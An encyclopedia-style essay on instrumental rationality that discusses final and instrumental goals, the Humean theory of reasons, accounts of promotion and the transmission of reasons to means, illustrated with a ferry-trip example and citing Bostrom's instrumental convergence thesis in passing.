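# Final goals and instrumental reasons in goal-directed agents

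## Goals, means and reasons

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality concerned with taking suitable means to one's ends. Nearly everyone who writes on practical reason accepts that there is such a part, and some philosophers think it is the only part. Philosophers disagree about whether having a goal gives an agent a reason to take the means, what sort of failing it is not to take them, and whether a creature that never responded to means could be an agent.

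In his instrumental convergence thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicts that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as survival and resources, whatever else they want, because these means serve such a wide range of final goals. It is hard to tell at first whether this prediction depends on the philosophers' dispute, partly because people use the phrase "instrumental reason" for several different things.

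An example helps to distinguish goals, means and reasons. Suppose Ana wants to be on an island tonight for its own sake, and nothing else matters to her tonight except the price of a ferry ticket. She can buy a ticket and take the ferry, or she can row there in a boat on the beach that anyone may use for free. The crossing by rowing boat is long, and she might have to turn back.

### Agents and their goals

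The word "agent" has stronger and weaker uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers once usually used "agency" to mean the exercise of a capacity for intentional action, but some now hold that there are different kinds of agency. The encyclopedia's entry on action places a spider's purposeful activity (Harry Frankfurt's example) one level below intentional action, and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people above both. A weak definition best suits the convergence thesis because the thesis is about agents of very different kinds. A goal-directed agent is a system that represents its circumstances in some way and is disposed to do what is likely, according to that representation, to bring about a certain state of affairs, which is its goal.

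This adapts the most widely held theory of desire. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The condition about belief excludes mere tics. A woman who stutters has a tendency to act in ways that produce stuttering, but she does not want to stutter. Being disposed to act also doesn't mean that one will act. Janet may want a yellow mango and still stay at home because she can't face going to the shops for one. Predictions of behaviour from goals therefore have to allow for the fact that a goal doesn't guarantee any particular action.

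The theory has counterexamples. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way out of nerves, even though he does not want to double-fault. Other theories tie desire to pleasure, or to seeing the thing desired as good. The weak definition includes neither, so a goal-directed agent need not enjoy reaching its goals or see them as good.

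A final goal, or end, is something an agent aims at for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it aims at because doing so helps to achieve a further goal. The distinction is old. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* gives wealth and flutes as examples of things people choose for the sake of something else.

The same thing can be both a final goal and a means to another goal. Aristotle thought that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for their own sake, since they would still choose each of them if nothing came of it, but also because they expect these things to make them happy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. Aristotle kept the phrase "final without qualification" for what people never choose for the sake of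 anything else, which he took to be happiness. This report uses "final" more loosely, so honour is a final goal of anyone who would want it even if it were not useful.

Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent pursues a goal for its own sake or as a means to something else. A miser and someone saving for a house can act alike for years, until the house comes up for sale and only the saver buys it.

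### What counts as a means

In everyday speech, means are tools or resources. Philosophers mostly use the word for the actions and choices that make use of them, and they accept many ways an action may serve an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes causing the end (flicking a switch to light a room), being part of it (playing one measure of a sonata), meeting a precondition (registering for a conference) and preventing something that might get in its way (vaccination against an illness that could interrupt the school year). An action with only some chance of helping may count too. Usage varies in borderline cases. When someone who wants to be civil refrains from yelling at a drunk outside the window, the encyclopedia's entry on desire treats the restraint as an instance of civility and hence as "not quite" a means to it.

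A means is necessary if the end cannot come about without it, and sufficient if taking it ensures the end. A merely helpful means is neither, but it contributes to the end or gives it some chance of coming about. Ana's ticket is necessary for travelling on the ferry, but only helpful for reaching the island, because she could row instead and the ferry might not sail. Whether a means is necessary depends on what else is available. If somebody takes the rowing boat away, the ticket becomes necessary for reaching the island too.

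A rational agent need not take every means to its ends. If Ana buys a ferry ticket, she has no reason to row across as well. Way points out in *Instrumental Rationality* that an agent need not always take the most efficient means either. Flying may be the most efficient way to get from London to Paris, but a slower route that allows a visit to friends can be more rational, because the traveller has other ends besides arriving.

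### Three questions about one reason

Suppose somebody remarks that Ana has an instrumental reason to buy a ticket. The remark could be an answer to any of three questions.

A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, such as buying a ticket. Philosophers usually take such reasons to be facts. In the standard example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. If reasons depend on his actual circumstances, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. A person's goal may be open to challenge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Theories that ground reasons in desires imply that he ought to press it, while theories that ground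 them in what is of value presumably imply that he ought not to.

The remark might instead be about whether Ana's attitudes fit together. The madman's and the gin drinker's do, since each intends what he believes will achieve his end. The central requirement here is means-end coherence, which is intending the means one believes necessary for an end one intends. With the rowing boat gone, Ana violates this requirement if she intends to reach the island, believes she will get there only if she now forms the intention to buy a ticket, and does not form it. Her attitudes are then incoherent whether or not the trip is a good idea.

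Intending is a stronger attitude than wanting, and it has stricter requirements for coherence. Way gives the example of someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film that is showing for the last time. It is not irrational to have both desires, even though one will go unsatisfied, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

Lastly, the remark might be about why Ana bought the ticket, or whether she will. A consideration that explains what an agent does is an explanatory reason, and it need not justify anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The benefit to the company explains the tax but isn't a reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. Many writers also distinguish motivating reasons,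 the reasons for which someone acts, from other facts that explain the action. For example, tiredness may explain why Ana forgot her ticket, but she did not forget it for that reason. "Explanatory reason" here covers both kinds.

A forecaster's reasons for predicting an action can be confused with the agent's reasons for doing it. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe a familiar contrast between theoretical reasoning, which is about why things happened and what will happen next, and practical reasoning, which is about what one ought to do. They think this contrast arguably neglects the fact that there are also better and worse reasons for belief. Someone who predicts that Ana will take the ferry, for example, ought to have good evidence. That evidence is a reason for the forecaster to believe that Ana will take the ferry, but it is not thereby a reason for Ana to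 take it.

*Explaining Reasons* rejects the usual view that the word "reason" has several senses. It takes the basic meaning to be an explanation of why something is so, and analyses a normative reason as an explanation of why acting would be good in some way. This may well be right about the word, but it would still leave two different things to explain, namely why it would be good for Ana to buy the ticket and why she bought it.

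### From a reason to an ought

Other reasons can outweigh even a genuine normative reason. Suppose a person has a reason to tell a joke, because it is funny, and a reason to keep quiet, because it will embarrass someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action calls each of these a pro tanto reason, one that makes an act right to that extent. What she ought to do all things considered depends on how the reasons weigh against each other. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, she ought not to tell the joke. If neither reason defeats the other, she may tell it but doesn't have to.

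Suppose Ana's goal does give her a reason to buy a ticket. The price is a reason not to. If she has also promised to sit with a sick neighbour tonight, it may be that she ought to stay at home, even though she still has a reason to buy the ticket. So having a reason to buy a ticket doesn't imply that she ought to, because other reasons may outweigh it. Even if she ought to buy one, it doesn't follow that she will, because that also depends on facts about Ana.

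### The expected utility of the ferry

For some purposes, decision theory replaces the metaphor of weighing reasons with numbers. Suppose Ana assigns a value of 10 to being on the island tonight and 0 to not being there. The ferry has a 0.9 probability of getting her there, and the ticket costs 1 on the same scale, with no refund if the ferry fails. The rowing boat is free and has a 0.5 probability of getting her there. Assume these probabilities are both Ana's estimates and the real chances, so she isn't acting on a false belief as in the gin-and-petrol case.

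The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, writes it as

EU(Aᵢ) = Σⱼ p(Sⱼ) · u(Oᵢⱼ)

where Aᵢ is one of the acts open to the agent, Sⱼ is one of the states the world might be in, p(Sⱼ) is the probability of that state, and u(Oᵢⱼ) is the utility of the outcome Oᵢⱼ that the act has in that state. The sum runs over all the states. Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose an act for which this sum is highest.

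| Act | If she gets there | If she does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a ticket, take the ferry | 10 − 1 = 9, probability 0.9 | 0 − 1 = −1, probability 0.1 | 8.1 − 0.1 = 8 |
| Row | 10, probability 0.5 | 0, probability 0.5 | 5 |

Buying the ticket is therefore worth 3 more to Ana than rowing. This figure depends on the alternative and on the price. If there were no rowing boat, her alternative would be staying at home, which is worth 0, and buying the ticket would be worth 8 more. If the ticket cost 4, the ferry and the boat would be worth the same to her.

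The table's descriptions of outcomes are crude. Thoma cites the decision theorist James Joyce's rule that a description of an outcome leaves too much out if the agent would care about some further detail. If Ana would rather arrive dry than soaked, "gets there" is too coarse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the theory itself the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, but lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The stipulations in Ana's case avoid the first three, but not entirely the fourth. An agent who considered only the worst possible outcome would refuse the ticket, since the ferry can leave her at −1 and the rowing boat cannot.

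In Thoma's account, the formula can guide Ana while she decides, serve as a standard for judging her choice afterwards, and help someone else interpret or predict what she does. These uses are separable, since Ana might choose well by the formula's standard without calculating anything, perhaps out of a habit of taking a ferry wherever there is one. None of the uses requires judging whether the island is worth reaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative version of the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. If the madman's war replaced the island and the numbers stayed the same, the calculation would give the same result.

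The formula cannot help us judge or predict an agent's choices if we infer her preferences only from her behaviour, as economists sometimes do. Wallace and Kiesewetter observe that one can then interpret almost any choice as an attempt to maximise expected utility. If Ana rows, she must have liked rowing. We cannot judge her by a standard she could not fail to meet, or predict what she will do from a hypothesis that fits whatever she does. To predict that she will take the ferry, we need some evidence of her goal that does not come from watching her take it.

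An observer on the quay might have that understanding. He knows Ana's numbers and has seen that she tends to choose accordingly, so he expects her to buy the ticket. He doesn't seem to have asked whether the island is worth her trouble, or whether she would be at fault if she rowed. But he did assume that she would respond to the fact that the ferry serves her goal better, and some philosophers hold that nobody can make sense of such a response without relying on claims about what agents ought to do. Must one settle what Ana really has reason to do to predict what agents like her will do?

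## The view that goals give reasons

According to the Humean theory of reasons, Ana has a normative reason to buy a ticket because buying it promotes something she wants, and every normative reason arises in the same way. The observer on the quay knew what Ana wanted and how well the ferry would serve it. If Humeans are right, these facts give Ana her reason, so he already knew what she had reason to do, whether or not he thought of it in those terms.

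The example philosophers now use most often comes from *Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder 2007), a book-length defence of the Humean theory. Ronnie loves dancing, Bradley can't stand it, and both are invited to a party tonight. Because people will be dancing there, Ronnie has a reason to go and Bradley has a reason to stay away. Since they differ only in what they like, their psychology must explain the difference in their reasons. Few philosophers would deny this about Ronnie and Bradley. The Humean theory is the much stronger claim that every reason depends on the agent's psychology in this way, including reasons to keep promises or to help strangers.

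*Reply to Shafer-Landau, McPherson, and Dancy* (Schroeder 2010) describes these as reasons in the objective sense. If nobody has told Ronnie about the dancing, it is still a reason for him to go, but he can't act on it. So, on this theory, even a perfectly rational agent may fail to do what he has reason to do, because he doesn't know enough.

### Hume and Williams

David Hume argued in section 2.3.3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that a passion doesn't represent anything as being the case, so it can't be false as a belief can. People call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a mistake about what exists or which means will work, but Hume held that, strictly speaking, only the mistaken judgment is unreasonable. He added that it isn't contrary to reason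 to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

It is doubtful that Hume himself held the Humean theory. If no preference or action can be contrary to reason, then Ana would not be acting against reason if she wanted to reach the island, knew that she needed a ticket and did not buy one. On this reading, Hume was a sceptic about practical reason and did not think that desires give people normative reasons. Schroeder, in *The Humean Theory of Reasons*, sees "an excellent case" for denying that Hume held the theory, which got its name because its defenders were loosely inspired by him. Quoting the *Treatise* therefore does little to support or refute the theory.

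Bernard Williams came closer to the modern theory in his essay "Internal and External Reasons", where he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from her existing motivations. He counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction among these motivations, as well as desires. In the same essay, he used the example of the man who mistakes petrol for gin to show that a desire resting on a false belief gives no reason. Deliberation can create new motivations, for instance when someone vividly imagines what an option would be like, but it has to start from something the person already cares about. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) contrasts Williams's view with Kant's view that knowing an act to be right is enough to give someone a reason to do it.

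The usual argument for the Humean theory starts from motivation, as Williams did. Schroeder uses a compact version from Elijah Millgram, a critic of the theory, which consists of two questions. How could anything be a reason for you to act if it could not motivate you? And what could motivate you except one of your desires? The second question presupposes the Humean theory of motivation, which is a claim about psychology. Schroeder thinks critics have made some fairly conclusive points against this argument. Even if it were sound, it would show only that nobody has a reason without some suitable desire. It would not show that the desire makes the consideration a reason, just as the fact that a fire needs oxygen does not show that oxygen started it.

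Schroeder offers a different argument, suggesting that we can find out what makes something a reason by looking at considerations that are reasons for some people and not for others. If Katie needs help and everyone has a reason to help her, her case tells us little, because anything that all people have in common might be the explanation. Ronnie and Bradley are a better test. People who have made different promises are a less useful test than they first seem, because they share a more general reason, to keep their promises, which explains the difference between them. For example, Al has promised to meet Rose at the diner at noon and Andy has promised to visit his mother in hospital, so the approach of noon is a reason for them to go to different places.

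Schroeder (2010), in *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, denies that Ronnie's reason also comes from a more general one, such as a reason to do whatever one wants. A Humean would have to explain the general reason by a desire too, which would be circular, or else admit one reason that no desire explains. Schroeder concludes that only Ronnie's liking for dancing and the facts about the party explain his reason. On this view, to have a reason is just to have a psychology of the relevant kind.

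This is a problem only for people who are already Humeans. Others can accept that some reasons do not depend on desires. They can say, for example, that there is a general reason to do what one would enjoy, and that Ronnie would enjoy the dancing. Schroeder admits in his reply that the book contains no direct argument against theories that ground reasons in value. He also prefers his own theory because he thinks we need to explain why two situations cannot differ in what there is reason to do without also differing in some other way. A theory that reduces reasons to facts about desires and their satisfaction can explain this, but so could a theory that successfully reduced them to something else.

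### What promotion is

The Humean theory needs an account of what it means for an act to promote a desire. On one strict view, an act promotes a desire only if it is a necessary means to satisfying it. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) tests this view with the case of a driver who wants to be home by six and can take one of three routes. Timely is ugly but will certainly get him home by six, Compromise is pretty and gives him a 50 per cent chance, and Scenic is just as pretty but is sure to make him late. Neither Timely nor Compromise is necessary, so the strict view gives him no reason to take either one in particular. Yet if he also likes a pleasant drive, taking Compromise might be sensible, while taking Scenic never would be. The chance of arriving on time must therefore give him some reason to take Compromise, and Schroeder argues that even a one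 per cent chance would.

This suggests that to promote a goal is to make it more likely. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the general form of such accounts:

A's φ-ing promotes goal G if and only if pr(G | A φs) > B

Here φ-ing stands for any act, pr(G | A φs) is the probability that agent A's goal G comes about given that A φs, and B is a baseline. The right baseline has proved surprisingly hard to specify.

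Schroeder takes the baseline to be the status quo, which Sharadin interprets as the probability of the goal if the agent does nothing. This works for Ana. If she does nothing, she has no chance of reaching the island, so taking the ferry and rowing both promote her goal. But suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, where somebody has fixed the competition in his favour, and he will get the job unless he does anything further, such as sending a polite enquiry. Doing nothing is then the only way to promote his goal. But on this account doing nothing can't promote it, because it can't make the job more likely than it would be if he did nothing.

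Stephen Finlay proposed another candidate, the probability of the goal if the agent does not do the act in question. Suppose instead that Artie will get the job if he emails the head of department or the dean, but will lose it if he emails the president of the college, and that he will email the dean if he doesn't email the head of department. Either email guarantees him the job, so on Finlay's proposal emailing the head of department doesn't promote his goal. If Ana would take the ferry whenever she didn't row, then rowing lowers her chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, so on this proposal it would work against her goal.

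The baseline might instead be the probability of the goal just before the act. In Sharadin's counterexample, Artie has got the job and now wants tenure. He is about to adopt one of three plans for publishing his work.

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.836 |
| Publish sporadically | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
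| Publish nothing | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The three plans are the only possibilities, so before Artie chooses, his probability of getting tenure is the sum of the products, about 0.911. Publishing regularly raises it to 0.95 and therefore promotes his goal. Publishing sporadically lowers it to 0.75, so on this account it harms his goal, even though he would probably still get tenure.

However, the baseline depends on what Artie was already likely to do. Suppose he were lazy, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for the same three plans. His chance of tenure before choosing would be about 0.171, so publishing sporadically would now promote his goal, even though its chance of leading to tenure is unchanged. It would be odd if a conscientious person lacked a reason that a lazy one has, merely because he was likely to do something better.

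Still, a colleague who heard that Artie had stopped publishing regularly might well tell him that he was hurting his chances. She would be right if she meant in comparison with publishing regularly, and it would be just as true to tell Artie that publishing sporadically helps in comparison with publishing nothing. Sharadin's preferred repair, which he developed with Finnur Dellsén, builds this comparison into promotion itself:

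A's φ-ing rather than ψ-ing promotes G if and only if pr(G | A φs) > pr(G | A ψs)

Here ψ-ing is some other act. Writing to the head of department rather than the president promotes Artie's getting the job, but writing to the head of department rather than the dean does not. In the Princeton case, doing nothing rather than sending an enquiry promotes his goal. When people say only that an act promotes a goal, the conversation usually makes clear which alternative they mean.

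If promotion is contrastive, then so are the reasons that depend on it. Ana has a reason to row rather than stay at home, but no reason, as far as reaching the island goes, to row rather than take the ferry. For a single goal, the account ranks the available acts by how likely each makes the goal, with no zero point above which acts help and below which they harm. An observer who only wants to know which act an agent will choose doesn't need a zero point, and the expected utilities in Ana's table were comparisons of the same kind. But on this account, the observer learns very little from being told that an agent has reason to do something until he knows the alternative, and Sharadin uses this point against the convergence thesis.

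He also discusses an account based on fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to fit goals, and it can do so to a greater or lesser degree. If Sia's goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, a world in which she has counted 99 per cent of them fits her goal better than one in which she has counted half. The account is:

A's φ-ing promotes G if and only if w(φ) ≻ w(@)

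where w(φ) is the world in which the agent acts, w(@) is the actual world before the act, and ≻ means "fits G strictly better than". Every grain that Sia counts promotes her goal, even if she has no hope of finishing.

The account can therefore handle impossible goals. Sharadin's example is the goal of achieving nothing, which is impossible because achieving it would be achieving something. The probability of achieving it is always zero, so no act can raise that probability. Yet someone with this goal seems to come closer to it when she thwarts one of her other goals.

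Taken alone, however, the fit-based account leaves out many ordinary means. A ticket in Ana's pocket makes her more likely to reach the island, but it does not make the world any more like one in which she is there. Although the account was meant to do without probability, its defenders recognize this problem and usually combine fit with probability. For goals that an agent might achieve, what counts as a means still depends mostly on probability. The contrastive account seems the best probability-based account, although Sharadin allows that others might also avoid the counterexamples.

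### Too many reasons

If even a one per cent chance is enough, people have a great many reasons, some of which look absurd. Schroeder describes an Aunt Margaret who wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars. Building a spacecraft in her backyard would promote her desire. His Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, and choosing victims and sharpening her axe would promote that. According to the Humean theory, both women have a reason to do these things. Most people would say that neither has any reason to, and critics take this to show that the theory is false.

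Schroeder replies that the reasons exist but weigh very little, and that this is why it sounds wrong to mention them. People usually discuss reasons to decide what to do, so anyone who says there is a reason to do something implies that the reason is worth considering. If the speaker doesn't say what the reason is, the listener has even more cause to assume it is weighty, because there is some slight reason to do almost anything and saying so would be pointless.

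Readers can test this explanation's prediction on themselves. If you tell someone that he has a reason to eat his car, he will think it plainly false. If you add that the car contains his recommended daily allowance of iron, the statement sounds a little less mad. If you then say that this is about as poor a reason as there could be, and that he shouldn't even consider eating his car, he may be willing to agree that he has a reason. If the original statement had been false, it is hard to see why these additions would make it easier to accept.

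The explanation works well for the car but less well for Lucille. Many people would still deny that her ambition counts even slightly in favour of sharpening the axe, even after being assured that the reason is weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2021 paper by Jan Gertken and Benjamin Kiesewetter as an objection to explanations of this type. Schroeder grants in his reply that his response is a kind of bullet-biting. He adds that a Humean could easily hold that only informed desires give reasons. This would resolve the case of the man with the petrol, but not Lucille's, because her desire may be fully informed.

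Schroeder's reply also requires Lucille's reason to be weak, and it isn't obvious why a Humean should think it is. She may want to be an axe-murderer more than anything else, and a sharp axe may be indispensable. Humeans have usually accepted what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the claim that a reason is weightier when the desire behind it is stronger and when the act better promotes that desire. This seems true of Ronnie, who would have more reason to go to the party if he liked dancing more, and less if there were plenty of other places to dance. The expected utility formula combines roughly the same two factors. But if Proportionalism is true of everyone, Lucille has a very weighty reason to sharpen her axe, and sharpening it may even be what she ought to do all things considered.

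Schroeder rejects Proportionalism. For him, a weightier reason is one that ought to carry more weight in deliberation, and this need not depend on how much the agent wants anything. Someone who cares nothing for other people's pain still seems to have a strong reason not to torture children, but the Humean theory seems to leave her with none. Schroeder suggests that several desires can each make the same fact a reason. If Susan wants coffee and also wants to talk philosophy, and philosophers gather wherever there is coffee, then each desire makes the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, and she would keep the reason if she lost either desire. Perhaps nearly any desire would give someone some reason to act morally, and without Proportionalism that reason might be weighty.

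Sharadin notes that this suggestion resembles the convergence thesis, because both depend on some acts serving almost any goal. Schroeder has since retreated from the suggestion. He now thinks it is enough if every moral agent has some desire or other that acting wrongly would frustrate, and he concedes that he said very little in the book about how such explanations would work.

Other Humeans doubt that the theory can do without Proportionalism. A broadly sympathetic review of *Slaves of the Passions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that Schroeder's account of promotion commits him to half of it. Suppose the goal already has a 50 per cent chance of being achieved. An act that gives it a 49 per cent chance does not promote it, so the agent has no reason to do that act. An act that gives it a 51 per cent chance does promote it, so the agent has some reason to do that one. Some reason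 always outweighs none, so the agent has more reason to do the act that better promotes the goal. The same is true of any two acts when the status quo lies between them. The reviewer admits that the argument, which depends on a fixed baseline, is incomplete. Rieder, in *Why I’m still a proportionalist*, argues that Proportionalism is the intuitive view for a Humean and that Schroeder has given no good reason to abandon it. *Still waiting for a plausible Humean theory of reasons* (2014) argues that Schroeder's replacement for Proportionalism risks being vacuous.

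Giving up Proportionalism also makes it harder to work out what agents ought to do from what they want. The review describes Schroeder's passions as masters who offer "little or no guidance". An observer who knew all of Ana's desires and every relevant probability could say that she had some reason to buy a ticket, but not whether it was better than her reason to eat her car. If he kept Proportionalism, he could work out how weighty her reasons were from the same facts he uses to predict her behaviour, but he would have to weigh Lucille's reasons in the same way.

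The Humean can accept either result, though neither is comfortable. A critic who finds both results incredible will probably reject the earlier assumption that Lucille could have a reason to sharpen her axe without having any reason to be an axe-murderer.

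## The view that means inherit the reasons for ends

A critic who denies that Lucille has any reason to sharpen her axe can still explain why other people have reasons to take the means to their ends. If there is a normative reason for Ana to be on the island, that reason also favours buying a ticket. Philosophers use the term "transmission" for the way a normative reason passes from an end to the means that serve it. Lucille has no reason to murder anyone, so no reason passes to sharpening her axe. On this view, adopting a goal does not by itself create a reason, and there is a reason to take the means only if there is already a reason to achieve the end.

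### Deciding to do something foolish

The best-known argument against the view that goals create reasons is the bootstrapping objection, which Michael Bratman raised in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose Leo has no reason to shave off his eyebrows but decides to do it anyway, and he needs a razor. If intending an end gave people a reason to take the means, Leo would have a reason to buy a razor merely because he had decided to shave off his eyebrows. If nothing counted against buying it, he ought to buy it.

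Way imagines a student who intends to pass a class and believes that he can pass only by cheating. His intention does not make it true that he ought to cheat. Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, goes further and holds that a plan to kill an innocent person gives no reason to buy poison, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) adds that reasons created by an act of will could not guide deliberation. If Leo is wondering whether to shave off his eyebrows, he wants to know what reasons there are to do it, and it doesn't help to hear that there will be one once he has decided.

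Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, finds it incredible that adopting an end could give someone a reason to pursue it. But Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that this objection fails in all its versions, at least against theories that ground reasons in mental attitudes.

Humeans can avoid much of the objection's force, because people can form intentions at will but usually can't start wanting something just by deciding to. A Humean could therefore agree that Leo's decision gives him no reason to buy a razor, but hold that a real longing to have no eyebrows would. Humeans can even accept transmission. As Way points out, they may hold that wanting to do something for its own sake gives a person a reason to do it, which then passes to the means. Their dispute with Raz is about whether Lucille's desire gives her any reason to commit murder,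 and the bootstrapping objection does not settle it.

### Raz's facilitative principle

Raz begins with things worth doing or having for their own sake, such as listening to beautiful music or understanding Kant. He assumes that their value gives everyone a reason to engage with them unless this is deeply impossible, as it is now impossible to attend the drinking party in Plato's *Symposium*. Engaging with them often requires other steps first, such as buying a train ticket or getting out of a chair. Raz calls these facilitating steps, and a sequence of them that would put someone in a position to act is a plan.

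His facilitative principle is that if an agent has an undefeated reason to do something, she has a reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would facilitate it. A reason is undefeated if no conflicting reason is stronger. The principle doesn't mention the agent's goals. If there is a fine concert on the island tonight, its value gives Ana a reason to go there, and so a reason to take some means of getting there. The observer on the quay has the same reason even if he doesn't intend to go, provided he has no stronger reason to do something else.

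Raz supports this view with the case of Annabel, who has a two-year-old child and cares only about her career. She plainly has a reason to feed the child, even though doing so is not one of her goals. It would make no sense to say that she has this reason but no reason to buy the food.

Whether an agent has a reason to take a step depends on the plan the step belongs to. Ana has a reason to take the ferry or to row, but she has a reason to buy a ticket only if she is taking the ferry. Plans can also have benefits and drawbacks of their own, so the reason to carry out a plan may be stronger or weaker than the reason for the end.

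### How much of the reason passes to the means

A cautious transmission principle would cover only necessary means: if an agent has a reason to φ, and cannot φ without ψ-ing, then she has a reason to ψ. This gives Ana a reason to buy a ticket once somebody has taken the rowing boat away, but not before. To cover ordinary choices among several routes, some philosophers accept a broader principle, which Kiesewetter and Gertken (2020), in *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, call Liberal Transmission:

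If A has a final reason to φ, and ψ-ing is a means to A's φ-ing, then A has a reason to ψ.

A final reason is one that does not itself come from a further end. If the principle were not restricted to final reasons, a reason could pass along a chain of means and end up supporting an act that defeats the original end. For example, you have a reason to make your friend happy, and buying him a present would do it. Stealing his money would enable you to buy the present, and killing him would enable you to steal the money. But killing him is not a means to making him happy, so the restricted principle gives you no reason to do it.

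According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Niko Kolodny's "Instrumental Reasons" (2018) rejects principles that focus on necessary or sufficient means. His own principle, General Transmission, passes reasons to means that are "probabilizing" and "nonsuperfluous". Roughly, the means must have some chance of helping, and the end must be one that would not come about just as well without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the problem with superfluous means. A doctor is sure to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would neutralise the first and then combine with it to form a third, which would also relieve the pain. The second drug would help to cause the relief, but even the slightest drawback would make giving it a mistake, which suggests that there is no reason to give it.

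Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, offers a formula for the strength of the reason that a means inherits:

w(a) = g × [pr(E | a) − pr(E | u)]

Here g is the weight of the reason to achieve the end E, w(a) is the weight that passes to act a, and u is the available act that makes E least likely. Bedke considers several of the baselines that caused trouble for accounts of promotion and concludes that u is the best baseline. It works well for Artie's plans for getting tenure, because it means he has a reason to publish sporadically rather than not at all, however likely he was to do something better.

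Suppose the concert gives Ana a reason of weight 10 to be on the island. In the last column below, she has a 0.2 chance of getting there if she stays at home, because a friend with a motorboat may pick her up.

| Act | Chance of reaching the island | Inherited weight if staying at home gives no chance | Inherited weight if staying at home gives a 0.2 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the ferry | 0.9 | 9 | 7 |
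| Row | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stay at home | 0 or 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The friend's motorboat weakens Ana's reasons to take the ferry and to row, but her reason to take the ferry is still stronger by 4. The ticket price is a separate reason against the ferry, with a weight of 1, which reduces the difference to 3. The observer calculated the same difference in expected utility, but he used 10 to represent how much Ana wanted to be on the island, whereas here 10 represents how much reason there is to be there.

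Bedke also requires that the act make the end more likely, not just be a sign of it. In Kolodny's example, a boxer makes the same telltale movement before every punch. He is more likely to land a punch just after making it, but the movement isn't a means to landing one. Kolodny excludes such cases by requiring some chance that the act helps bring about the end.

Bedke objects that Kolodny's condition can favour the wrong act. Suppose a nuclear warhead is approaching and an interceptor already on its way has a 0.5 chance of stopping it. A second interceptor would raise the chance to 0.75, but it has only a 0.25 chance of helping, because the first would have to miss and the second hit. An electromagnetic pulse would arrive before the first interceptor and have a 0.4 chance of working, but it would raise the overall chance to only 0.7. The condition seems to favour the pulse, although the second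 interceptor makes a successful defence more likely. Bedke allows that a broad enough reading of "helps to bring about" might remove the difference.

### Means that cost too much

Kiesewetter and Gertken imagine a president with a mild headache who could take a pill or launch a nuclear missile that would instantly kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. Either would end the headache, so Liberal Transmission implies that he has a reason to launch the missile. They note that restricting the principle to undefeated reasons and sufficient means would not avoid this result. On Bedke's formula, launching the missile inherits exactly as much weight as taking an equally reliable pill, and the two options differ only in the reasons against launching.

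Raz, Bedke and Kolodny reply, much as Schroeder did about Aunt Margaret, that the reason exists but is too heavily outweighed to be worth mentioning. Kiesewetter and Gertken doubt this. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reasons to save one other painting, but it doesn't sound odd to say there is a reason to save that one too. They also find it just as hard to believe in the president's reason even when it is clear that a "reason" may be too weak to matter.

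They suggest that the president has a reason to take some means of ending his headache, but that this does not give him a reason to take each particular means. Under further principles, a reason for an end also gives a reason for the necessary means and for the best means. Ana would then have a reason to take the ferry, if that is the best means, but no reason specifically to row. She may still seem to have more reason to row than to stay at home. They reply that this can be true simply because rowing is the better option overall. In that sense there is more reason to touch one's nose than to kill an innocent person, even if nothing counts in favour of doing so.

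Kiesewetter and Gertken's proposal avoids the problem in the missile case, but it does not replace Bedke's formula because they set aside how much weight passes to the means. Philosophers who keep Liberal Transmission can no longer object to the Humean theory merely because it implies many absurd reasons. But they can still distinguish the president's case from Lucille's, because ending a headache has some value, while murder has none.

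### Ends that will not come about

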